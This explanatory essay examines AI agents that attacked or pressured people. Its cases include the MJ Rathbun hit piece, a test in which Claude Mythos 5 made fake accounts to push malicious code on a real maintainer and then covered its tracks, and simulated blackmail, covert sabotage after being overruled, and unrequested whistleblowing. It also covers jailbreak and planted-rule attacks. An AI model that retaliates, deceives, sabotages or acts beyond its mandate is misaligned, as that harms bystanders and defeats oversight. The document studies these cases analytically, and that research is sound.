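TomWikiAssist, the agent that Wikipedia editors blocked in March 2026, mostly protested. According to The Wikipedian, it complained on its talk page that an editor had called it a "clanker", a slur for robots, and that posting the string that stops Claude models was "targeted interference" with its part in the discussion. It also argued that asking who ran it amounted to an attack on its operator. That argument was weak because the agent had already volunteered a name.

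The complaint meets the first and last conditions for retaliation, since the agent would have had nothing to complain about if nobody had tried to stop it. It was also directed at a particular editor. But the agent asked uninvolved editors to take the matter to the proper noticeboard, where the accused editor could have answered before facing any consequences. Answering a complaint is a small burden that most communities accept in return for a way to correct mistakes. Ten baseless complaints against the same editor could reasonably be called retaliation.

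The blog post that followed is closer to retaliation, because it portrayed two named editors as hostile and its readers heard only the agent's side. Still, most of it is better described as protest, because it criticised what the editors had done in the dispute and did not invent motives for them.

The agent gave strangers the full name of its alleged operator, who may have been the person most exposed. This disclosure was not retaliation either, because the operator had not obstructed anything. An agent can harm someone it has no dispute with by being careless about their privacy.

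Agents do not always protest when they are obstructed. On 19 March, Wikipedia editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings about its edits. The account went quiet, and Wikipedia blocked it.

### The UK AI Security Institute incident

A more serious case of pressure came in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the open internet. The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)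 reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get into the test network through a public software project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to the project, researched the maintainers, and created fake accounts to press one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the agent complaining to a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair".

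The institute found no resulting harm, though it said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were vigilant. It accepted part of the blame. Its staff had deliberately allowed the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the intended solution appear to be off limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

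This was pressure and deception rather than a published attack. The fake accounts were there to support the code, and nothing in the institute's account suggests that the agent published accusations against the maintainer. Any harm would have come from people running the software rather than reading about him. It wasn't retaliation either, because after the refusal the agent hid its tracks and looked for another way to get the code accepted, without punishing the maintainer. Its remark about fairness sounds like MJ Rathbun's complaints of prejudice, so a tone of grievance is not enough to identify retaliation. The label also doesn't indicate severity, since malicious code in a public project could do far more damage than a hostile blog post.

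Shambaugh had called the matplotlib post an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper", meaning an attempt to manipulate someone who controls what enters widely used software. That phrase fits the July incident better than his own case, because MJ Rathbun's code was a genuine, if fragile, speed-up and the agent made its accusations openly.

### What the model treated as real

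During the July test, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. Its behaviour would be less alarming if it had good reason to conclude that they were. The institute and Anthropic each published an analysis in October.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run in a simulation. When a long task fills a model's working memory, the model writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

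With about four added statements, most of Mythos 5's responses stated that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. Yet the model continued the attack in all 25 replays that included all 16 statements. When the researchers also added a section containing "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25. Constantin reports that the model kept attacking a project "even after it was told its targets were real", but according to Järviniemi and colleagues' report, that result comes from these replays, which put no real project at risk.

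The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. Another was that the dates were in 2026, which was the current year. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. Mythos 5 gave such reasons more often than less capable Claude models did, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning".

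They then tested eight models on 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Mythos 5.1's low rate is encouraging, but newer Claude models also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, which may explain some of the improvement. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. All of these scenarios were security challenges, so they provide little evidence of how often an agent would put pressure on somebody in ordinary work.

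Mythos 5 showed that a model can give the right answer about harm when asked and then do the harmful thing while working on a task. In the matplotlib case, MJ Rathbun's advice to "fight back" and its later
 apology, which promised to read projects' policies first, are therefore both weak evidence of how the agent would have behaved after the next rejection.

### Whether software can retaliate

Many readers object to the word "retaliation" for anything a program does. On Shambaugh's blog, nstp told him that he was fighting with a piece of software and that "There is NO ONE THERE". The argument behind this objection goes roughly as follows:

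1. To retaliate is to harm someone out of a motive, such as anger or a wish to get even.
2. Only something with feelings, or at least with interests of its own, can have such a motive.
3. A language model has neither, because it only produces text that fits its input.
4. So an agent cannot retaliate, and anyone who says that it did is mistaken.
5. The mistake is harmful, because it moves the blame from the operator to the machine.

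The first premise is the weakest. People often name an act after its pattern. They say that a chess program attacks a queen without believing that it dislikes the queen. A company that dismisses every worker who complains is retaliating, and an observer can recognise this without knowing what any manager felt. A defender of the premise could rightly answer that the managers do have motives, even if nobody can prove them, but the pattern still justifies the accusation.

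If the word can refer to a pattern, the conclusion doesn't follow even if the second and third premises are both true. This helps because the third premise is hard to settle. An agent that writes about being wronged may just be continuing a familiar kind of text, so its words are poor evidence of whether it has feelings.

Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's blog, compared AI to a typewriter, which can't take responsibility for anything, and put any blame on the human. A reader of Shambaugh's blog, signing as "ag", suspected that AI enthusiasts benefit from blurring the line between what users intend and what a model generates, because deliberate abuse can then pass for an innocent error. Calling an agent "angry" does encourage this blurring. But it is consistent to say that an agent retaliated and that its operator is to blame, just as an owner can be to blame for a dog that bites.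 Another reader, Mons, replied to nstp that the absence of anyone behind the keyboard was exactly the worry, because the damage could still be real.

A better objection is that the definition's second condition seems to bring back the motives that the definition left out, because it requires that the agent acted "against" a person and didn't merely harm them along the way. This is partly true, but an experiment could test for this kind of purpose. Suppose researchers had MJ Rathbun's model, files and transcript, and replayed the event 100 times in each of three versions. The numbers here are invented.

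| Version of the event | Hostile posts if the agent is punishing | Hostile posts if it is applying pressure |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer merges the code | 1 | 1 |
| The maintainer closes the request but could reopen it | 40 | 40 |
| The maintainer closes it and the project deletes the task for good | 38 | 3 |

The first two rows test whether the attack depends on the obstruction. The third separates punishment from pressure, since an agent that attacks just as often when the attack cannot change the outcome is not trying to change it. Running this test does not require knowing whether the model feels anything. Järviniemi and colleagues reason similarly when they infer a bias from the direction of the model's errors. They put "motivations" in quotation marks and suggest that the bias is probably towards completing assigned tasks, but say that this is difficult to analyse.

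No one has run such a test on MJ Rathbun, and it would be difficult now without the transcript. "Retaliation" is a reasonable name for what the agent visibly did, but no one knows how reliably it would do so again.

### Hard examples

An accurate post can still be retaliation. If MJ Rathbun had made only claims that readers could check, such as the claim that Shambaugh closed its request without reviewing the code, the post would have been fair criticism. A project that makes decisions in public should expect some harsh comments about them. But if the agent had collected every mistake Shambaugh had made in ten years and published them in a list that named him, the post would have been a punishment even if every entry was accurate. A useful check is whether the material helps readers judge the decision.

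A true post about a private matter fails that check more clearly. If an agent responds to a rejection by revealing a maintainer's illness or divorce, the information has no bearing on the code, and the rejection obviously explains the timing. Privately threatening to reveal the same secret unless the maintainer meets a demand would be blackmail. Evidence of bribery is harder to judge, because the public has a good reason to want it even if the agent only went looking after a rejection. Publishing it could be both whistleblowing and retaliation, and it would be a mistake to ignore the bribery because of how it came to light.

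When an angry operator orders the post, the operator is retaliating and the agent is the means. The target suffers the same harm, and the post still wouldn't have existed without the rejection, but a person decided to respond to the rejection that way. In Shambaugh's view, the agent was at least willing to carry out the attack, whereas ChatGPT or Claude would refuse such a request when used through their own websites. The reader "ag" replied that the operator wouldn't need to ask for a manipulative hit piece. The operator could ask for an emotional response arguing against discrimination, and a model might treat that as an acceptable request. If so, the operator could supply the anger and the model could supply the personal accusations, and neither the instruction nor the model's usual behaviour would look like retaliation on its own.

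## What leads an agent to attack a person

If MJ Rathbun's operator had ordered the matplotlib post, the order would be explanation enough. Shambaugh doubts that there was one. In *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, an interview he gave some months later, he called the operator's hands-off account "more probable than not". If he is right, there are five main explanations for what the agent did:

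1. The persona file described a combative character, and the model acted it out.
2. The rejection blocked the agent's task, and the agent looked for another way to get what it wanted.
3. The model imitated the call-out post, a common kind of online writing in which somebody publicly accuses a named person of bad behaviour.
4. The agent's character drifted as it edited its own persona file and read other agents' posts.
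5. The agent had a standing order to blog, and nobody read the posts before they appeared.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, because they explain different parts of the event. For example, a standing order to blog explains why the agent posted, but not why the post was hostile.

### The persona file, line by line

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study in which twenty researchers tried to break six OpenClaw agents over two weeks, reports that OpenClaw inserts the persona file into the model's input on every turn. The default operating instructions from January 2026, when the software was still called Clawdbot, also direct the agent to read the persona file before doing anything else. These instructions, in *AGENTS.md*, describe the file with the words "this is who you are".

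The operator published MJ Rathbun's persona file, and The Shamblog reproduced it in full. Two OpenClaw documents are useful for comparison. The *SOUL.md template* is the default persona file, here in its July 2026 version. The *SOUL.md personality guide* is for operators whose agents sound bland. It includes the "Molty prompt", which an operator can paste into a conversation to have the agent rewrite its own file.

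| MJ Rathbun's file | Closest OpenClaw text |
|---|---|
| "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" | Default: "You're becoming someone." |
| "Just answer", with a ban on openings like "Great question" | Guide: almost the same words |
| "Have strong opinions", with a ban on "it depends" | Guide: almost the same words |
| "Don't stand down. If you're right, you're right!" | None |
| "Be resourceful. Always figure it out first." | Default: "Be resourceful before asking." |
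| "Brevity is mandatory." | Guide: the same words |
| "Call things out", with "Charm over cruelty" | Guide: almost the same words |
| "Swear when it lands." | Guide: almost the same words |
| "Be funny." | Guide: "Humor is allowed." |
| "Champion Free Speech." | None |
| "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." | Default: four separate boundaries |
| "Not a slop programmer. Just be good and perfect!" | Guide: "Not a sycophant. Just... good." |
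| Instructions to read the files and update them | Default: the same words |

The overlap with the guide is too close to be a coincidence. Both texts contain the same sentence about an obscene compliment that "hits different than sterile corporate praise". The guide is undated, so the Molty prompt may not have existed in this exact form in early February, although a note in it about a garbled file name suggests that somebody had copied it from elsewhere. The simplest explanation is that the operator pasted in this prompt, or an earlier version of it, and the agent did the rewriting. A single pasted request could have produced, within a minute, nearly all the lines that sound like a model's writing, which Shambaugh had counted as evidence of gradual self-editing.

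The rewrite may also have removed the default file's most important instructions, which are to "be careful with external actions (emails, tweets, anything public)" and to ask before acting externally when in doubt. MJ Rathbun's file contains neither. The first was in the default by late March, since an installed copy from that month, *SOUL.md* (2026), includes it. The Molty prompt contains an instruction to delete every rule that sounds corporate, meaning anything that "could appear in an employee handbook", and most employee handbooks have a rule about public statements. An operator who wanted a livelier assistant could therefore have lost the caution about publishing without noticing.

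By late November, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* had new wording: "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for." This might not have stopped the matplotlib post, because the operator had asked for blog posts in general.

Of the lines somebody added, "Don't stand down" fits the post best. It also tells the agent not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it, which gave the agent a reason to see any refusal as bullying before one happened. In the log it published on the day of the attack, Rathbun drew a very similar lesson, "Fight back", and added that the rejection "won't stop me". The line about being a god may have made a routine rejection look like an insult, but in the log Rathbun argues about speed and equal treatment and doesn't claim to be great. There is even less sign that "Champion Free Speech" had an effect, since the agent complained of discrimination and its log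 never mentions speech or censorship. The blogger Theahura, whom The Shamblog quotes, suspected the lines about godhood and free speech but called the whole file "a very tame configuration".

Other lines in the file should have discouraged the attack. "Charm over cruelty" and "Don't be an asshole" both forbid roughly what the agent did. But the second leaves the agent to decide what counts as being an asshole, and people who believe they are victims of discrimination rarely think they are behaving badly. The ban on leaking private information doesn't clearly cover what anyone can find with a web search, and an agent could easily interpret "everything else is fair game" broadly.

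The agent also ignored much of the file. It wrote 1,100 words despite the rule on brevity, and its log contains no swearing or obvious jokes. Those rules may only concern its replies to the operator, but if the persona controlled what the agent wrote, the writing should have shown more of the persona's voice. The Decoder wrote in a heading that the file "drove the agent's aggression", but nobody has established that. Replaying the rejection with the default file would test the claim. If hostile posts were just as frequent, the persona explanation would be doubtful. Nobody appears to have published such a test for this or any other file.

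### Why no jailbreak was necessary

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to bypass a model's training to refuse harmful requests, often through layered role-play or strings of odd characters. Shambaugh found no sign of one in the file. This puzzled many readers, who assumed that a model with safety training would attack a person only if somebody had disabled that training.

Refusals depend on the model recognising that a request is harmful, and here no single step looked harmful. Programmers look up each other's contributions all the time. Writing an opinion piece is a normal task for a model, and so is saving a file to GitHub. The harm came from combining these steps and adding invented claims about a real person's motives.

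Obvious tricks may work less well than plain requests. In a study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher tried to make an agent post a fake system announcement on Moltbook, with instructions for other agents hidden in encoded text. The agent decoded the text and refused. It also refused when he put the instructions in an image or used fake commands to suggest that its safety settings had been switched off.

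In a later test, a plain request worked much better. A researcher impersonated the owner of an agent called Ash, which ran on the open model Kimi K2.5. She told Ash that someone called "Haman Harasha" was trying to harm the owner and all Jews, and asked it to spread the word as widely as possible. Ash emailed its full mailing list and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but an unrelated suspension blocked the post. Within minutes, several people in the study asked the researcher about the message.

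Ash thought it was obeying its owner, so the test doesn't show that an agent will start an attack by itself. But Ash did publish a serious accusation without checking whether it was true. The log from the matplotlib case also contains no sign that the agent looked for evidence against its theory of Shambaugh's motives, or that it asked him.

Models will also search for damaging material when a user wants it. In simulations by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro searched the files of a user's ex-wife to build a dossier for a settlement. In another run, it found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member. 2026 models could therefore research a target without elaborate prompting, although these users had asked for the research.

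### A blocked goal

The idea that agents act against people who obstruct them comes largely from *Agentic misalignment*, a set of experiments that Anthropic published in 2025. In them, 16 models from several developers played "Alex", an agent that handled email at a fictional company. In the main scenario, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. It then read emails showing that the company was taking a more global direction, that an executive named Kyle planned to replace Alex that afternoon, and that Kyle was having an affair.

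Anthropic ran each model 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The rate was much lower for GPT-4o (15%) and Qwen3-235B (9%). Llama 4 Maverick never attempted blackmail with the original prompt, but did so in 12% of runs after a small addition to the prompt.

The researchers also tested the two pressures on the model separately. In some versions, Alex had a conflict over goals but was assured that nobody would replace it. In others, it faced replacement by a better model with the same goals. Either pressure alone led at least some models to behave harmfully, and none did when both were absent. The version with only a goal conflict is closest to the matplotlib case, since Shambaugh rejected some code but did not threaten the agent's existence.

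The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic deliberately closed off the harmless options. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to persuade Kyle, that the board was out of reach, and that his likely successors agreed with him. When ethical options were available, the models preferred them. MJ Rathbun had many such options, including asking Shambaugh to reconsider, appealing to the other maintainers or moving on to another project. Its log lists an appeal, but as something to consider later if the "gatekeeping" continued.

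Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has attempted blackmail in this test. Some of the improvement may come from models recognising the test, since Claude misbehaved more in the 2025 experiments when it stated that the situation was real. Willison quotes the system card for Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to report full results because the model often remarked that it was being tested.

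Later models from other companies still work around people who overrule them. Lynch and colleagues' 2026 simulations include a fictional AI laboratory where an agent has objected twice to an experiment. The project leader tells it the decision is final and restricts its posting in the discussion channel. Gemini 3.1 Pro then interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, so it replaced the data the experiment needed with zeros and reported a success. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once. The other ten models never did, but most sometimes stopped or changed the experiment without permission and told the team they had done so.

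The researchers had searched for scenarios that would provoke this behaviour, and in 12 of its 20 runs Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work. In both this scenario and the matplotlib case, however, a person with the authority to refuse the agent did so, and the agent continued by other means.

MJ Rathbun's log gives some direct support to this explanation. It records the closure under "Obstacle encountered", and later lists a missing command and the wrong web address as obstacles too. An agent that has just worked around two technical faults might treat a maintainer's decision as a third. But a blocked goal explains the timing of the attack better than it explains why the agent chose to make personal accusations. Insulting a maintainer is a bad way to get code merged, and an agent whose job was to fix bugs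 in scientific software had thousands of other bugs to choose from.

### Imitation of the call-out post

A language model first learns to predict the next words in an enormous collection of human writing. That collection includes many stories in which outsiders blog about being turned away by somebody with power over a project. People in open-source software have long written such posts after a project rejected their code or banned them.

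People who write the posts tend to name the offender, quote the offending remark, search the offender's past for hypocrisy, infer a discreditable motive, and end with a principle that concerns everybody. The agent's article and the summary in its log have all of these elements, and the summary includes the conclusion that Shambaugh was "protecting their ego". In the commands the agent recorded, the placeholder for its comment to Shambaugh is "[link and callout]".

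Jeff, a reader of The Shamblog, thought imitation was the whole explanation. He passed on a friend's description of the models as "simple, reactive mimicry programs", and said the agent was responding the way it saw others respond on the internet. Imitation would also explain the apology. People who publish a call-out usually post a public apology with lessons learned once readers turn against them, and the agent did the same soon after the criticism arrived. An agent with a settled wish to punish Shambaugh would have had less reason to apologize.

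The best experimental support comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from committing blackmail. Anthropic considered two explanations, that later training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour or that it came from the model's original training on text and later training had failed to remove it. It now considers the second largely right. Anthropic then trained a model on documents about Claude's intended character and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories resembled the test. This suggests that stories about AIs affect how a model behaves, so stories about badly behaved AIs in its original training could plausibly have made its behaviour worse.

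A related experiment suggests that examples of good behaviour alone have a limited effect. When Anthropic trained Claude on cases in which a model had resisted temptations much like those in the test, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses were rewritten to include the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%. All of this evidence concerns Claude and tests such as blackmail, and nobody knows which model wrote the matplotlib post.

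Imitation alone would predict more attacks than occur. If rejection and the ability to post were enough, agents would be attacking maintainers every day, yet Raskin and colleagues found that few flagged requests drew any protest from their authors. Something else must make an attack a more likely continuation in some cases, and a persona file that tells the model to call things out is an obvious candidate.

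Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026), written about agents that seemed to be founding religions and plotting, suggests setting aside whether the agents mean it and looking at causes and effects in the outside world. On that view, an agent that copies a call-out post and publishes it has made a real accusation against a real person, even though some people find it reassuring that the agent was only imitating.

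### Accusations that nobody requested

Another possibility is that the agent acted partly from imitation and partly from something closer to conscience. Developers train models to care about fairness, and the agent described its treatment as discrimination, so it may have had ordinary values but badly misunderstood the facts. If so, a better understanding of why a project might reserve easy tasks for beginners would do more to prevent a repeat than more training in good values.

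Agents sometimes report wrongdoing unasked. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, an agent works on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who is closing his company and has moved $35,000 of its money to himself. He asks the agent to send investors notices with a figure that hides the payment. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notices, then found stronger evidence of what he had done and passed facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure. Marcus told it to stop taking actions, but while he was away it warned the investors not to rely on the notices.

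The same model, GPT-5.5, often protected Marcus instead, altering the company's records in his favour in 13 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 for DeepSeek V4 and 1 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Whether the agent covers for a person or exposes him seems to depend on small differences in what it reads and when. Lynch and colleagues consider both responses wrong and say that the agent should have refused to help any further. They quote OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, which at the time barred models from acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality".

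Shapira and colleagues saw a milder case outside a simulation. A researcher had asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Their owner then sent a routine reminder to check email, and both agents posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. After reading Mira's summary, Doug warned that the researcher was "running the same pattern on both of us", though nobody had asked for an opinion of her. The two agents then agreed on a more cautious policy.

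Doug's warning was accurate and useful. The researchers welcomed it but also saw the risk that agents would spread mistaken judgements about people in the same way, so they ran the test with the false accusation. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.6, could see the researcher's actual requests, and kept the warning to a channel their owner could read. MJ Rathbun had much less evidence against Shambaugh and a much larger audience.

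### Drift

An agent that can edit its own persona file could change gradually. A slightly combative file leads to a combative exchange, the agent concludes that it should stand its ground, and it writes that conclusion into the file. Reading other agents' posts could speed up this change. For instance, the mock religion on Moltbook invited agents to run a script that would rewrite their SOUL.md with its five tenets.

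MJ Rathbun had the opportunity to add the line "Don't stand down" to its file, since it could edit the file and had spent time on Moltbook. The operator cannot say when the line was added, and the agent was no clearer about where the file came from. In its last description of its own configuration, it wrote, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

The match with the Molty prompt seriously weakens this explanation, because it accounts for most of the file's tone without any drift. Two of the three remaining additions contain mistakes that models seldom make, "Your a" and "ammendment", so a person probably typed them. The third, "Don't stand down", could still have come from drift, and it is the line that fits the attack best. But there was little time for drift, since the agent's GitHub account was only about two weeks old.

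Experiments show that an agent treats people differently when someone changes its written rules, but they don't show the rules changing without someone's intervention. In a study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher with no authority over the agent Ash got it to follow a shared document of rules that he could edit. He or a colleague then added a table of "banned members" with invented offences. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the chat server, including one of the study's researchers. No one has identified an outsider who tampered with MJ Rathbun's files.

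Drift can also happen in an agent's notes. The operator had told MJ Rathbun to reflect on improvements, and the log of the attack ends with lessons such as "Research is weaponizable". If the agent saved those lessons and loaded them in later sessions, they should have made it more aggressive. As far as anyone knows, it attacked nobody else, which suggests that the lessons didn't last or that the criticism and the operator's advice to act more professionally outweighed them. (The OpenClaw guide, as it happens, gives "maintain professionalism at all times" as an example of a bad rule for a persona file.)

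The file's missing history matters most for the line "Don't stand down." Drift in the file is one of the best explanations for the attack if the agent added that line after an argument on Moltbook or GitHub, but it explains almost nothing if the line was there on the first day.

### The order to blog

The operator told the agent to blog frequently, and not only about code. According to the operator's statement on The Shamblog, the instructions also included "document engagement on GitHub". A maintainer's comment on a closed pull request is engagement on GitHub, so a post about Shambaugh's decision was within those instructions, even if the operator did not intend a personal attack.

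Shapira and colleagues' experience shows how much such instructions matter. An OpenClaw agent can in principle use its scheduled sessions to pursue a project for days, but their agents almost never did. Even one instructed to act autonomously kept asking its owner what to do next. Faulty scheduling was partly to blame, but even after fixing their setup, the researchers did not see agents organise their own work without explicit instructions.

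MJ Rathbun's operator had the agent manage its own reminders and told it to answer comments without asking. An agent that regularly checks in with its owner gives the owner a chance to notice that something is wrong. This operator had trained the agent out of that habit, or at least told it repeatedly not to check in.

The order to blog is the explanation that needs the fewest assumptions, since it rests on what the operator admits and on public posts. It explains how the agent could publish a hostile post immediately, but not why the post was hostile, which is the most important part. The agent had written a mild post under the same order the day before, so something else must have caused the hostility.

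### Do models refuse in chat what they do as agents?

Shambaugh has said that ChatGPT or Claude would refuse to write such an attack through their own websites. Anthropic made a similar claim in 2025, saying that models that "would normally refuse harmful requests" used blackmail in its simulations. If this is true in general, testing a model as a chatbot is a poor way to predict how it will behave as an agent.

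Anthropic's later work suggests that good behaviour learned in one format does not fully carry over to another. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour consisted of conversations without tools. To check whether this mattered, Anthropic's researchers put a smaller model through a reduced version of that training. Its rate of harmful behaviour in agent tests fell slightly and then stopped falling. In another experiment, they took ordinary chat exercises, mostly harmful requests that the model should refuse, and added tool descriptions and varied background instructions. The tools were useless for the task and the user's messages stayed the same, but the model improved faster on the agent tests, though the effect was small.

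Refusals in chat are hard to compare with misbehaviour in agent tests, however, because the two situations differ in who proposes the harm as well as in whether the model has tools. In chat, a user asks for blackmail, which makes the harm easy to recognise, whereas in Anthropic's simulations the model comes up with the idea itself while doing something else. A fair test would change only one of these factors at a time. For example, a chatbot could receive MJ Rathbun's persona file, the closing comment and a request to write up the day's work. It might well produce something unpleasant about Shambaugh, even though it would refuse a request for a hit piece.

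Other results show that the line between chat and agents is less sharp than the claim implies. Shapira and colleagues' agents refused several harmful requests, including one to send an email with a forged sender and one to alter stored messages by bypassing the email program. Misbehaviour also occurs without tools or a long task. Lynch and colleagues gave models a single message asking them to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The other AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct answer was no. When the message stated that this answer would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 86% of cases. When the stated consequence was reversed, the rate was 17%.

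The claim is partly right. Models trained mainly on conversations behaved worse as agents, and Anthropic has since reduced that gap in the tests it reports. The claim can't be tested directly for the matplotlib post because the operator has not said which model was running that night. Shambaugh may be comparing a well-trained chatbot with a different model.

### Which explanations fit the matplotlib post

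It's hard to divide responsibility for an attack between an agent's persona file and the rejection of its code. As an invented example, suppose researchers replayed the event 100 times in each of four versions. With the default persona file, they get no hostile posts after a merge and 2 after a rejection. With MJ Rathbun's file, they get none after a merge and 40 after a rejection. It would be pointless to ask whether the file or the rejection was responsible for most of the 40, because using the default file would reduce them to 2 and merging the code would eliminate them.

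The public evidence most strongly supports the claims that the rejection triggered the attack and that the attack reached the public because nobody reviewed the blog's posts. Both claims rest on dated posts or the operator's admissions. The persona file probably made the attack more likely because it included "Don't stand down" and omitted any caution about public actions. Nobody has tested the file, so this is a judgement based on how models usually respond to instructions. Imitation best explains the article's form. Drift has the least support because most of what it was meant to explain has a simpler source.

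The attack may also have been a matter of chance. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model with the same files might nearly always have let the matter drop. If one rejection in a thousand led to a published attack, 10,000 rejections would still produce about ten attacks. Experiments with 20 runs per model cannot reliably detect anything so rare. Even when a model misbehaves in none of 20 runs, its true rate of misbehavior could be as high as 16%, by the method Lynch and colleagues use for their error bars. One famous case is therefore weak evidence that this persona file was especially dangerous.

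The persona and imitation explanations are the hardest to separate. "Call things out" is both an instruction in the persona file and the name of the genre, so a phrase like "calling out the gatekeeping" in the agent's log could come from either. Any influence from Moltbook would appear only in the notes the agent loaded that day. The session transcript should contain those notes and the name of the model. It might also contain the model's reasoning, which would help, though Lynch and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect what produced the behaviour. Even with a complete transcript, researchers would still need to replay the session with a different persona file, without the order to blog, or with a different model, and count how often the attack still appeared.

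## When a hostile post is defamatory

Shambaugh called the matplotlib post defamation, and The Decoder wrote in a headline that the agent had "defamed" him. No court has ruled on the post. A claim would be harder to win than the word "defamation" suggests, because defamation law mainly deals with false statements of fact, and the most hostile lines in the post are guesses about what Shambaugh was feeling.

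A defamation claim can have up to six elements: the statement is one of fact, it is false, it identifies the claimant, it reaches at least one other person, somebody is at fault for it, and it damages the claimant's reputation. Legal systems differ on who must prove some of these elements, and a few do not require fault.

### The elements in American law

The most difficult part is usually telling fact from opinion. The leading American case, *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), began with a brawl at a high-school wrestling match in Ohio. A newspaper columnist wrote that the coach, Michael Milkovich, had lied under oath at a hearing. The Ohio courts treated the column as opinion, partly because it ran on the sports page, where readers expect exaggeration. The US Supreme Court reversed and refused to create a separate exemption for opinion. Somebody who writes "In my opinion John Jones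 is a liar" implies that they know facts that show he is one, and those facts may be false.

The Court contrasted this with accusing a mayor of "abysmal ignorance" for accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin, an accusation that nobody could prove false. It also confirmed that the First Amendment protects exaggeration that no reasonable reader would take literally. In an earlier case, a local newspaper had reported that people called a property developer's negotiating position "blackmail". The Court held that even a careless reader would have understood the word as strong language, not an accusation of a crime.

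The media lawyers Counts and Argentieri write in *Demystifying the Law on Opinion* that the central question is whether a reasonable reader would understand a statement to assert a defamatory fact, or to imply that the writer knows of undisclosed ones. A writer who states the facts and then draws a harsh conclusion is therefore safer than one who hints at knowing more. But the Court said in *Milkovich* that a writer can still imply a falsehood if the stated facts are incorrect or incomplete, which matters a good deal for the matplotlib post.

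Small errors don't make a statement false in law if its gist is true. If the agent had given one of Shambaugh's speed-ups as 25% when it was 24%, he would have no claim. In the United States, the claimant has to prove falsity when suing a media organisation over a matter of public concern. The Supreme Court has left open whether that also applies to other defendants, so it is unclear whether someone suing over an agent's blog post would have to prove it false or the defendant would have to prove it true.

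The falsehood must also be the kind that harms a reputation. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* covers the retraction of quotations that Shambaugh never wrote. In one, which The Shamblog reproduces, he supposedly warned that agents can research people and publish stories about them at scale. Attributing those words to him was a serious mistake by a news outlet, but they make him sound sensible, so it would be hard to call them defamatory.

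Identification and publication are easy to show here because the post had Shambaugh's full name in its title and anyone could read it. A username is also enough to identify someone if some readers know who uses it, so the Wikipedia editors whom the agent Tom named on its blog might have been identifiable. Publication requires only one reader other than the target, but an article left unopened on the operator's computer would not count.

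In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, sued for defamation over a civil-rights advertisement that contained minor errors. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a public official must prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the publisher acted out of spite. The Court later extended this rule to public figures.

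In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), a magazine had falsely called a Chicago lawyer a "Leninist" and implied that he had a criminal record. Its managing editor had made no effort to check. The Supreme Court held that states may let private people win without proving actual malice, but may not impose liability without fault. Most states chose negligence as the standard. *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) therefore goes too far in stating that American claimants must prove "intent", because carelessness is often enough. When an agent writes the post, a court would also have to decide whose carelessness or knowledge counts.

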